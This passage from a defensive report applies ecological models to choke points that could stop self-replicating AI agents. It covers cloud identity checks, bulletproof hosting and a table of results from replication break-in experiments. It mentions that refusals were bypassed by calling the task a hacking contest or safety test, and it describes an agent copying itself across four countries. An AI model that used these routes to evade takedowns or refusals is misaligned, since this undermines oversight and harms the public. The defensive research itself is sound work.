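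The barrier was incomplete because introduced animals spread the fungi. Wild boar, which reached the island in 1999, dug up and ate fungi in the plantations. Nuñez, Hayward and colleagues (2013), in *Exotic Mammals Disperse Exotic Fungi That Promote Invasion by Exotic Trees*, planted seeds in sterile soil mixed with animal droppings. Foreign fungi colonised about 30% of the seedlings grown with boar droppings and 15% of those grown with droppings from introduced deer, but none of those grown with sterilised droppings. Ecologists repeated a 2001 survey of the island a decade later and found that the share of introduced species that had become invasive had not risen, but the existing invaders had become denser.

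Pines also need few kinds of fungi, though they may live among several hundred species in their native forests. *A single ectomycorrhizal fungal species can enable a Pinus invasion* (Hayward, Horton and colleagues, 2015) sampled roots from 104 pines in and around a plantation in Chilean Patagonia and found only four species of fungus in the 71 trees that yielded fungal DNA. Most trees more than 250 metres from the plantation had only one, *Suillus luteus*, which produces many hardy spores that animals spread over long distances. Removing the other three fungi would probably have done little to stop the invasion. Similarly, a replicator may use many suppliers when they are available but need only one of each kind, and the most important supplier may be the one that is easiest to reach from anywhere.

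A lack of partners is not always the main limit on an invasion. At another pine plantation, roots picked up fungi in soil from up to 200 metres away, and seed-eating animals were a stronger barrier than a lack of fungi from 25 metres outward. Most of what ecologists know about partners in invasions comes from observation rather than experiment, according to *Mutualisms fundamental mediators of biological invasions*, so the greenhouse work on Isla Victoria is unusually good evidence.

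### Coextinction

An established species can also lose its partners. Coextinction is the loss of one species because another it depended on has disappeared. *Mutualistic strategies minimize coextinction in plant–disperser networks* (Fricke, Tewksbury and colleagues, 2017) simulates this with a simple rule. When a partner disappears, a species' chance of extinction is the share of its interactions that were with that partner, multiplied by how much it depends on such partnerships overall. If a bird gets 40% of its fruit from one kind of tree, and fruit makes up half its diet, losing that kind of tree gives the bird a 20% chance of extinction.

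Earlier simulations often assumed that every species depended completely on its partners, which made species with few partners look most at risk. Fricke and colleagues checked this assumption against records of which fruits 406 bird and mammal species ate in 29 places. Animals that ate mostly fruit tended to use more kinds of plants, while those with few plant partners mostly ate other things. Adding this pattern to the simulations greatly reduced coextinctions. Replicators may come to show the same pattern, because those that relied on a single supplier would be the first to disappear in a takedown, and an agent that can plan might line up several suppliers in advance.

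Losses can also accelerate. *Mussel parasite richness and risk of extinction* models the parasites of freshwater mussels in the United States and Europe. Few parasites disappear when the first mussel species die out, because many can switch to another host. The losses then rise quickly as fewer hosts remain. If every threatened mussel species died out, about 21% of the parasites would die out too. Closing a replicator's suppliers one by one might likewise seem useless for a long time before it started to work.

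However, these are predictions, and there is little field evidence for them. *An annotated list of fish parasites (Isopoda, Copepoda, Monogenea, Digenea, Cestoda, Nematoda)* cites a 2009 review that reported that no well-documented coextinction of a vertebrate parasite was known, and *An interdisciplinary approach to improving conservation outcomes for parasites* still describes the rates as speculative, with little empirical study.

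### A threshold when both sides need each other

Two species that need each other can die out when they are too rare to support each other, even though larger populations would survive under the same conditions. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Hale and Valdovinos reviewed 90 years of two-species models and found that many have a population threshold below which this happens, with stable coexistence at higher numbers, as long as the benefit from extra partners levels off. This threshold is most typical when neither species can survive without the other, but it can also appear when only one depends on its partner to survive.

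A small example shows how it works. Take two identical species with N individuals each. Each individual produces 0.6·N/(100 + N) offspring a year, a figure that rises with the number of partners but never reaches 0.6. Individuals die at a rate of 0.2 a year, plus 0.001·N for crowding. The growth rate per individual is then

0.6·N/(100 + N) − 0.2 − 0.001·N

The birth and death rates are equal at N = 100 and at N = 200. With 50 of each species, the birth rate is 0.20 and the death rate is 0.25, so both species die out. With 150 of each, the birth rate is 0.36 and the death rate is 0.35, so both species grow to 200 and stay there.

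The threshold moves when the basic death rate changes. At 0.1 a year, the species need only about 27 individuals each to survive, and they settle at about 373. At 0.22, deaths always exceed births, so both species die out whatever their starting numbers. A population that looked stable at a death rate of 0.2 would collapse if that rate rose by just 10%. *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect* reports a similar result in a model of microbes that feed each other in a tank with a steady outflow, where changing the outflow rate can create or move a survival threshold.

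Most of a replicator's suppliers don't need it, so this kind of mutual collapse is unlikely with an ordinary cloud company. It is more plausible with a partner that depends on agents for its income, such as a broker who sells accounts only to them. If defenders removed enough agents, the brokers would lose their income and close, and the remaining agents would find it harder to start copies. The replication number, R, would then depend on population size. In the example above, R is 0.8 with 50 of each species and slightly above 1 with 150, so measuring it in a large population would overstate the danger from a small one.

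### How a soybean punishes an idle partner

Partners can also withdraw when they stop benefiting from the relationship. Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small root lumps called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. This takes energy, and several strains usually share one plant, so a strain that did no work could benefit from the nitrogen that the others supplied. Legumes cannot reliably keep such strains out of their roots.

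In 2003, researchers in California and Edinburgh tested whether soybeans punish bacteria that stop fixing nitrogen once inside the roots. They took a strain that normally cooperates and replaced the air around some of the roots with argon and oxygen, which left so little nitrogen that the bacteria could fix only about 1% of the usual amount. Both groups of bacteria were the same strain, so any difference in how the plant treated them had to be a response to how much nitrogen they supplied. The researchers repeated the test on whole plants, on one half of a root system, and on single nodules. The idle bacteria had about half the reproductive success of the working ones. Within 48 hours, oxygen levels inside the idle nodules had also dropped, which suggests that the plant punishes the bacteria by restricting their oxygen supply.

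Kiers (2006) then let the bacteria fix nitrogen at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% or 100% of their potential. The more they fixed, the better they reproduced, so the penalty seems to increase gradually as the bacteria fix less. It was also harsher when the plants received nitrate, which gave them nitrogen without the bacteria's help. A business with plenty of other customers can likewise be stricter with agents than one that gets much of its income from them.

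Idle strains still persist. One possible reason is that a plant may be unable to punish one strain in a nodule without punishing the others. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* (Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2007) reports that nodules with several strains are common in field-grown lupines. A company that sells computing power through a reseller has the same difficulty if replicators and ordinary customers share the only account it can see.

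### What would make a partner withdraw from an agent

The soybean responds to how much nitrogen arrives, so it does not need to identify a bad strain. A hosting company could similarly accept customers it knows little about and cut off those that don't pay. But this would not remove a replicator that pays on time, because the company gets what it wants and any harm falls on other people, much as the partnership of pines and fungi harms the native forest.

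To make such a company withdraw, defenders have to make the relationship less valuable to it. Hale and Valdovinos note that many mutualisms can shift into parasitism when circumstances change, and a fine could cause such a shift. If a company earns $40 a month from an agent's account and faces a $10,000 fine for serving a replicator, keeping the account loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 0.4% a month. But a fine that applies only to companies that knew what the customer was would encourage them not to find out, so it would have to come with a duty to check.

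Even without the threat of a fine, a partner might withdraw because it learns that its customer is a replicator, or because its own suppliers threaten to drop it. Individual helpers weigh similar risks to their own accounts and reputations. None of this works on a partner that expects to earn more from the agent than it could lose, or that operates where nobody will enforce the penalty. Defenders would have to cut off that partner's own suppliers or stop the agent from reaching it.

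### Essential and substitutable resources

How much a lost partner matters depends on what else can do its job. In the nineteenth century, the chemist Justus von Liebig popularised the rule that whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to a crop's needs limits the crop's growth. Extra nitrogen does not help a plant that is short of phosphorus. The ecologist David Tilman later distinguished essential resources from substitutable ones in his models of competition between species. Two resources are essential if an organism needs both and neither can replace the other, and substitutable if either will do, as two kinds of prey may be for a predator.

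For essential resources, growth depends on the smaller of two amounts:

growth = the minimum of (growth that resource A allows, growth that resource B allows)

For perfectly substitutable resources, the amounts add up, after weighting each by how useful it is:

growth = a function of (a·A + b·B)

Computing power and a model are both essential to a replicator, and neither can replace the other. Two cloud companies are substitutable sources of computing power. Money is harder to classify because a replicator that rents computing power needs it, but one that can also break into computers could steal computing power instead.

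In the virology section's calculation, halving the chance of obtaining any one requirement halved R. That is right when a copy makes one attempt to get each thing it needs, but Liebig's rule implies it can be wrong when the agent already has more of something than it can use. Suppose a population can afford ten more machines but has only enough accounts to rent four. Halving its budget changes nothing, because it can still pay for five, but halving its accounts leaves it with two new machines instead of four. Defenders who measure only the money they have seized could therefore believe they were making progress while the population grew as fast as before.

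### Two suppliers out of three, and two out of 300

Suppose copies are spread evenly over several equally large suppliers, and defenders persuade two of them to close every replicator's account. Each new copy tries one supplier at random and fails if that supplier is closed to it. As in the earlier example, each copy starts 0.4 others a day and defenders remove running copies at a rate of 0.2 a day, so R is 2.

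| | Two of three closed | Two of 300 closed |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies lost at once | 67% | 0.7% |
| R if new copies try only one supplier | 0.67 | 1.99 |
| Average number of tries if copies keep looking | 2 | 1.01 |
| Time to regain the lost numbers once R is back at 2 | 5.5 days | about 50 minutes |

The closure brings R well below 1 when there are three suppliers, so the population shrinks, but it makes almost no difference when there are 300. Defenders would then have to close more than 150 to make the population shrink. Even with three suppliers, the decline lasts only while copies keep trying the closed ones. A copy that remembers its failures finds the open supplier in two tries on average. If the search takes few resources and the open supplier has spare capacity, R returns to nearly 2.

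The main advantage for defenders of there being only three suppliers is that they can close all three. Each closure moves more of the surviving copies to the remaining suppliers, so the last closure is the most valuable. In Chile, the last supplier would have been the fungus *Suillus luteus*.

Real suppliers are rarely equal in size, so counting company names can overstate or understate how many would have to be closed. Three hundred hosting brands might all rent space in the same three data centres, and closing those three would shut down every brand. A market with three large companies may also have many small ones with plenty of spare capacity for a small population of agents. Defenders therefore need to know how many independent suppliers could support the population, including ones it does not use yet.

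### Five tests of a durable choke point

The evidence from ecology and virology suggests five tests of whether a choke point will keep working once replicators start looking for a replacement.

1. The need is essential. If every supplier of this kind closed, the replicator could not run or could not copy itself, and nothing of another kind would do instead. A service that merely makes the agent faster or cheaper to run fails this test.
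2. Suppliers are few. Defenders should count independent suppliers that are able to support the population, as they would for the hosting brands above. They should also check whether those suppliers would cooperate, since a single one that refuses may be enough to keep the population going.
3. Use is visible. The supplier, or somebody watching it, can tell a replicator from an ordinary customer by what it does. Soybeans pass this test because they can respond to the nitrogen that each nodule delivers.
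4. Replacement is slow. Finding another supplier takes the replicator longer than it takes defenders to remove the existing copies.
5. Closure costs legitimate users little. They can do without the resource, or defenders can close it to replicators alone. HIV's second receptor fails this test because blood stem cells need it too.

For the fourth test, suppose a closure stops all new copying but leaves existing copies running. If defenders remove them at a daily rate r, a population of N copies takes about ln(N)/r days to fall to one. With 1,000 copies and a removal rate of 0.2, that is about 35 days. If the agent found a new supplier after a week, about 250 copies would remain to resume copying. If the closure also stopped the running copies, as closing their only model provider would, defenders would not have to wait, but stored files could still restart the population later.

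The strictest of the five tests is whether a dependency is essential, because cutting off one that isn't can't stop a population by itself, however well it does on the other four. Visibility reduces disruption to others, since a supplier that can recognise replicators can turn away only them. A choke point may still be worth closing in an emergency, even if replicators can quickly find a replacement, to allow time for a takedown.

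### Where markets differ from forests

The comparison is weakest on speed. For decades, pines on Isla Victoria were held back by a lack of fungi beyond the plantations, and neither the trees nor the fungi could search for the other. An agent that loses its hosting company can compare prices and open an account elsewhere within hours. New suppliers may also reach it through advertising, and someone may start a company to serve customers that others refuse. A count of suppliers is therefore out of date as soon as serving replicators becomes profitable.

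In a market, defenders can also warn hundreds of companies about a particular pattern of use within a day, an option that a forest does not offer. The companies can then all act at once, before the population has adapted to the first few closures. Whether they do depends on the incentives already described.

Nobody has counted replicators gaining and losing hosts the way ecologists count seedlings at different distances from a plantation. Without such field data, we can't fit any of these models to populations of AI agents, and the rates in the worked examples are only illustrations. Removal experiments like those proposed in the virology section could supply some of the missing numbers if researchers also timed how long an agent takes to get a working copy running with another supplier. They would have to repeat the test with each new AI model, since replacing a supplier might take one model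 a week and its successor an hour.

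## Renting compute: cloud accounts, identity checks and cost

To rent computers over the internet, a replicator has to sign up with a cloud company like any other customer. Each step of signing up gives the company some information about the customer and a chance to turn it away.

### What the provider can see and refuse

A customer first opens an account, usually with an email address and often a phone number. The cloud company can see the network address behind the request and whether other accounts share the same details. It can reject sign-ups that look automated.

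A cloud provider may ask for proof of identity, such as a passport or a company registration. Many providers skip this for small customers and accept a working payment card instead, since the bank that issued the card has already checked its holder. Every model tested in RepliBench failed the identity-check task, but a replicator will face this barrier at only some companies.

The payment method shows the provider a name, a country and whether charges go through. A provider can refuse prepaid cards or cryptocurrency, and it can suspend an account when a payment fails.

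The next obstacle is the quota, which limits how many machines of each type an account can run. Large cloud companies often give new accounts a quota of zero for their most powerful graphics processors. The customer has to ask for more and explain why, and an employee may read the request. Companies that specialise in renting out graphics processors tend to be less strict.

Once a customer has an account, it has to keep paying and follow the provider's rules. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, point out that a provider already knows from its billing how much computing power each customer uses, and can restrict or shut off access at any time. A chip seller can't do that after the sale. But billing records show how long a machine ran and little about what it computed. Providers don't normally read their customers' files, and a replicator's inference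 looks much like that of a firm running a customer-service chatbot. A provider is more likely to learn of a problem from someone the agent has harmed than from its own records.

### What one copy costs per day

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors that run it. Their size in memory is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The model also needs some more memory for the text it is working on.

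Rental prices change with the supply of chips. In 2025 many companies charged $2 to $4 an hour for a data-centre processor and well under a dollar for a gaming card. The table assumes $3 an hour for a processor with 141 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's H200, and $0.50 an hour for a gaming card with 24 gigabytes. The costs in the table change in proportion to these prices.

| Model | Weights | Hardware | Cost per day |
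|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 16 GB | 1 gaming card | $12 |
| Largest model in Air and colleagues' replication tests | 119 GB | 1 data-centre processor | $72 |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 4 data-centre processors | $288 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 8 data-centre processors | $576 |

The last two rows show the same model at different levels of precision. Rohlf (2024) noted in *AI Replication* that an agent always knows exactly how long its resources will last, and that it can make them last longer by accepting less precise output. With $5,760 in savings, the trillion-parameter model could run for 10 days at the higher precision or 20 at the lower.

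### Competing with paying customers

In online discussions in 2026, some sceptics argued that these costs would keep rogue agents from spreading far. Hosting one of the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, is difficult and expensive without economies of scale. A rogue agent would also have to bid for machines against companies, criminals and governments with equally good models and more money. It could afford a smaller model, but would then have to compete for work against better ones. On this view, an agent's prospects depend on how capable its model is compared with its competitors' models, which is why GPT-3 could probably have made its owner rich in 2011 but a business built on it today would fail.

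Running a model is cheaper at scale because a server can answer many requests at once. If a company keeps 50 customers busy on the eight-processor machine, it spends about $11.50 a day on each. An agent that has the machine to itself pays $576 a day for the same model. Falling prices don't remove this disadvantage, because the model becomes cheaper to run for everyone, and the price of the work it can do is likely to fall too.

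However, fifty agents could share one machine as easily as fifty customers can, although they would all stop if the provider closed that account. A replicator also doesn't have to be the best in the market, since it survives as long as it covers its rent. The sceptics' argument also applies mainly to honest work. A thief's income depends on how well the victims protect themselves, so a small model that gets better at stealing can earn more even if larger models improve faster. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect slow growth among replicators that run large models and earn money legally, but it is much weaker for small models, which are already cheap and keep improving.

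### Proposals to check who rents

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power for AI to verify their customers' identities, as banks have long had to do. At the time, American cloud companies had no such obligation when renting out advanced chips.

Under the proposal, the checks would apply to customers who use more than a set amount of computation. Providers can work out each customer's use from the chip-hours they bill. The government would review the threshold regularly as training methods became more efficient. Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched official risk profiles, and the government could order them to refuse some customers. Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on Chinese use of American cloud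 services, which they thought would be hard to enforce and would drive customers to other suppliers.

In a footnote, they also imagined an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself, and they wanted providers to make sure that whoever rents compute is a legitimate legal entity. But they designed their scheme to find companies training the most advanced models, and it didn't cover inference, which is all a replicator needs.

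The US executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A copy running on eight H200s, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 400 years to reach that figure. A thousand copies would together take about five months, and a provider would notice only if it knew that their accounts belonged together. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that compute providers should have legal obligations connected with the deployment of AI as well as its development.

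The US government took up part of the idea in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the proposed rule would also cover foreign resellers of American cloud services, which would close an obvious gap. But an account in an American's name could escape the full check, because the proposal concerns foreign customers.

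The proposal has not become law, as far as the public record shows. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer* (2024) traces the proposal to a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and the October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which removed part of the proposal's legal basis.

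### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A newer American rule does regulate who can use rented chips, but its purpose is to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips. US law already restricted sales of these chips to Chinese companies, but they could still rent them in other countries. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, the company Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology firms.

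The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company is covered if it or its parent company has its headquarters in one of these countries. Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and those that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that file reports. Recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies don't count towards the limit on remote access.

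According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power, at one data centre or across several that work as a single system. A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, but the requirement also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after buying the chips.

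Very little of this would affect a replicator. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rates the H200 below 21,000 units, so the limit corresponds to more than 570 of these chips. A data centre could run 71 copies of the trillion-parameter model on eight chips each and stay under the limit, even if the customer were a Chinese company. A replicator also has no headquarters, and the rule doesn't cover one that rents through a person or company in Portugal, for example. The rule may still help indirectly, because data centres that have to investigate their largest customers will know more about who is using their machines.

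Some Chinese data centres face a more explicit duty to check identities. Since January 2026, the US has considered, case by case, applications to sell H200-class chips to China. One condition, published in the Federal Register, is that the buyer must use rigorous identity checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

### Inside a bulletproof host

Stricter rules at ordinary cloud companies could push replicators towards hosts that tolerate crime, known as bulletproof hosts. Criminals have used these hosts for decades to run spam campaigns, fake pharmacies and networks of hacked computers. The best evidence on how they work comes from MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed more than seven years of records from its seized servers, including orders, prices and payments.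 They found that the records matched a police wiretap and archived copies of MaxiDed's website.

MaxiDed was a marketplace on which 14 outside merchants offered servers that they rented from legitimate hosting companies. It owned no network itself and took 20% of each sale. Customers saw only MaxiDed's name. The merchants stated what kinds of abuse they would allow on each server, and the hosting companies often did not know they were part of the arrangement.

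Merchants listed 14,931 server packages that openly allowed abuse, and customers bought only about a fifth of them. The servers came from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers sold, but only five of the fifteen supplied both of the leading merchants, and hundreds of other companies were available. Noroozian and colleagues concluded that pressuring the hosting companies was unlikely to work.

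Criminals didn't pay much extra, either. The median price of a dedicated server was $146 a month if the provider allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't. For virtual servers, which share a physical machine, the median was $35 against $25. Only servers for the riskiest uses cost much more, at about three and a half times the price of one where abuse was banned.

Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company shut a server down early, so they rented for shorter periods when they planned something riskier. In the riskiest category, the median lease was 31 days and 19% of servers went down early. That is a removal rate of roughly 0.7% a day, compared with 20% a day in this report's earlier examples. At 0.7%, a population of replicators would grow as long as each copy started more than one successful new copy every five months.

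These figures can't be applied directly to AI agents, because MaxiDed's customers ran spam tools and attack software on ordinary servers between 2011 and 2018. Machines with large graphics processors are scarcer and more expensive, and their owners may watch them more closely. But a replicator that did honest work might attract fewer complaints than a spammer.

### What might have hurt MaxiDed

Noroozian and colleagues looked for other weak points in the business. Two merchants offered 89% of the abuse-tolerant packages and made 70% of the sales, so removing them would have done real damage, but nobody outside MaxiDed could have identified them. Investigators often look for criminal resellers in public records of who controls each block of internet addresses. When the researchers checked a sample of MaxiDed's servers at 22 reputable hosting companies, only 24% of the records showed that the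 hosting company had passed the addresses on to someone else, and none named MaxiDed. Published lists of abusive addresses included only a small share of its servers.

Payments were a less promising choke point than they first looked. MaxiDed relied heavily on one online payment service, WebMoney, and PayPal became hard for it to use in 2015. But it already accepted Bitcoin, and it added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017.

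The business took in $3.4 million over seven years but kept only about $280,000 before paying for staff and offices, and it lost money in 2017 and 2018. Profits were low partly because its operators used $400,000 worth of servers for their own file-sharing site without paying for them. Had they paid, the profit would still have been only about $680,000. Noroozian and colleagues suggested that even a small rise in costs might make such a business unsustainable. They saw taking down the whole platform as the other real option, though police can rarely do this.

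Thin margins would make a replicator vulnerable in the same way. Suppose a copy earns $100 a day, pays $72 a day for its machine and has to pay a month's rent, $2,160, in advance for each new copy. It saves $28 a day and can start a new copy every 77 days. If 0.7% of copies are removed each day, R is about 1.9. If rent rises by 20%, the copy saves less than half as much and has to pay more in advance, so it takes about 190 days to start a new copy and R falls below 0.8. If it has to move to a bulletproof host that charges 40% more than the original rent, it pays $100.80 a day, which exceeds its income, and it eventually runs out of money.

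The $100 figure is invented, and a copy that earned $300 a day could easily cover these increases. But the example shows that identity checks can be useful even when a replicator can avoid them, because the providers that still accept it may be too expensive.

### Resellers and markets without identity checks

The market has changed since MaxiDed closed. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes how the dominant companies have disappeared and been replaced by a larger number of newcomers, which often work through layers of resellers and change their infrastructure frequently. Taking down the leading hosts seems to have left defenders with more hosts to find. Other hosts own as much of their equipment as possible. According to Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other online abuse, some of these buy their internet connections from large network operators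 that vet customers loosely. Such a host has fewer suppliers who could cut it off, but those few are easier to identify.

Even an honest reseller hides its customers' identities from the cloud company, which can't close the shared account without cutting off legitimate customers too. The reseller could check identities itself, but it may have little reason to.

Some hosting companies accept cryptocurrency and ask only for an email address. On decentralised markets, owners of spare graphics processors rent them directly to strangers, and software handles the payments. A renter may need only a cryptocurrency wallet. Both kinds of service have many lawful users, including people who value their privacy or have no bank card.

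These markets suit small models better than large ones. A private owner typically has one or a few gaming cards, but a trillion-parameter model needs several large processors with very fast connections between them, and such hardware is mostly in data centres. An agent could spread a model over separate machines, but slow connections would delay every word it produced, and each owner could switch off their machine at any time. A decentralised market usually still has a website, a company or a group of developers that maintains its software, so defenders would have somebody to approach, even if that person or group couldn't remove a particular renter.

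### How rented compute does on the five tests

Whether rented compute would be a durable choke point depends mainly on the size of the model.

| Test | Small model on one gaming card | Trillion-parameter model on eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| Is it essential? | No. Stolen or borrowed machines would also do | Nearly. Few computers outside data centres have enough memory |
| Are suppliers few? | No. There are hundreds of companies and many private owners | Fewer, but resellers make them hard to count |
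| Is use visible? | Barely. The account looks like a hobbyist's | Partly. A customer who spends $576 a day is worth a closer look |
| Is replacement slow? | No. It may take minutes where nobody checks identity | Often. Quotas and identity checks can take days |
| Is closure cheap for others? | No. Checks would burden students and hobbyists | Mostly. The typical customer is a business that can prove who it is |

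Rented compute is a reasonably good choke point for large models but fails every test for small ones. Even for large models, replacing lost servers is slow only if most providers are strict, because a replicator needs to find just one that isn't. In the MaxiDed case, merchants found hundreds of companies that would rent them servers without looking into what the servers were for.

This suggests basing identity checks on the machine a customer wants to rent instead of the total amount of computation, which is the basis Egan and Heim proposed. A provider could require proof of identity from anyone who rents, for example, more than 250 gigabytes of connected graphics memory, and require its resellers to do the same. That would cover a trillion-parameter replicator from its first hour without affecting most hobbyists. It would miss the model that Air and colleagues tested, which fits on a single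 processor. The government would also have to lower the limit as smaller models became more capable.

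## Running on stolen machines: servers, office networks and household devices

A replicator that runs on stolen machines needs no money or proof of identity. Air and colleagues estimate that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so stealing one saves $24 to $48 a day. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) puts the attacker's cost for each additional infection at zero.

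But to steal a machine, the replicator has to find one that it can reach over a network and that has a weakness it can exploit. The machine also needs enough memory to run the model, or a connection to another machine that has enough. The network has to carry the weights, which can be ten thousand times the size of an ordinary worm.

Ordinary worms are small, but their fixed methods make them easier to block. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. But it always used the same flaw, and Microsoft had released a patch months earlier that blocked that route of attack on any computer where it was installed.

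### From borrowed machines to hacked ones

Early self-replication tests did not require agents to break into a machine. In 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave agents direct access to a second machine and asked them to copy themselves onto it. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 70% of attempts with a simple harness.

Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research also tested the break-in. They gave each agent the address of a server running a deliberately flawed web application. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get a password, log in, install a model with its harness, and check that the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models installed those of the largest Qwen model. The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

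| Model | Released | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | | 0 of 25 | 0% |
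| Qwen3.6-35B | | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Newer models have replaced the Claude and GPT models in the table, so the top of the range is probably higher now. The smallest model did better than the largest open-weight one, which suggests a replicator doesn't have to carry the biggest model it can find. Refusals were common (Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first server), but describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test could get around them.

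On these easy targets, agents often broke in but failed to get a working copy of the model running. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and had a working copy in 2. Its successor, Opus 4.5, transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs and started the software that serves the model in 26, but only 6 of those copies answered requests. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to transfers that timed out or to agents that ran out of room in their context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once.

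They also tested whether copies could make more copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server, 9% when a copy attacked a second, and 6% when a copy of that copy attacked a third. At those rates, all three attacks would succeed on the first try about once in a thousand times. But a replicator can try again, and a one-in-three chance of success on each try gives a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once in six independent tries.

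In one run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, from there to Finland, and from Finland to India, exploiting a different security flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out that the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between neighbouring machines, but anyone trying to shut it down would have had to deal with several jurisdictions.

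### A worm in a simulated office

Air and colleagues always told the agent which server to attack. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, released a worm into a simulated company network and let it choose its own targets. The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and smart devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

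The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. Only 44% of attempts gained administrator control. Attempts failed most often because the agent had the right idea but wrote faulty code. The worm still spread because other copies returned to machines that the first attempt had failed to take.

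Three more machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness supplied the published warnings and instructions, and the agents took control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm with a fixed set of attacks would have needed a programmer to add each new one.

The worm relied heavily on its harness, the program built around the model. The agents made frequent errors when they wrote their own installation commands, so Guan and colleagues gave them prewritten tools for copying and starting the worm. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over, and the model mainly dealt with unexpected problems. The result shows what a small model can do inside a skilfully built harness. A model that escaped without one would have to write it first.

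The worm added about three machines a day over the week. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, whereas it would have accelerated if every copy had spread at a constant rate. In a network this small, copies soon run out of easy targets, and these agents reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine. We therefore can't infer the worm's doubling time on a larger network from this experiment.

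### Fifteen television boxes

Both of those studies needed data-centre processors. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether cheap household devices could replace those processors. Zhou and Freeman work on the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and split Google's open-weight Gemma4-26B model across them, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study. Each box had four gigabytes of memory and held two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculations. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. At that rate, an agent that needs 500 tokens to think through and write its next command would take more than 20 minutes.

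The boxes' hardware was sufficient, but the researchers installed the model themselves, so the test doesn't show that an agent could have set them up. In another test, the small model Qwen3.5-9B had to get an 8-billion-parameter model running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, from a hobbyist circuit board to a desktop computer with a gaming card, and it succeeded on eight. Conventional worms usually fail at this task because their programmers have to prepare for each kind of machine in advance.

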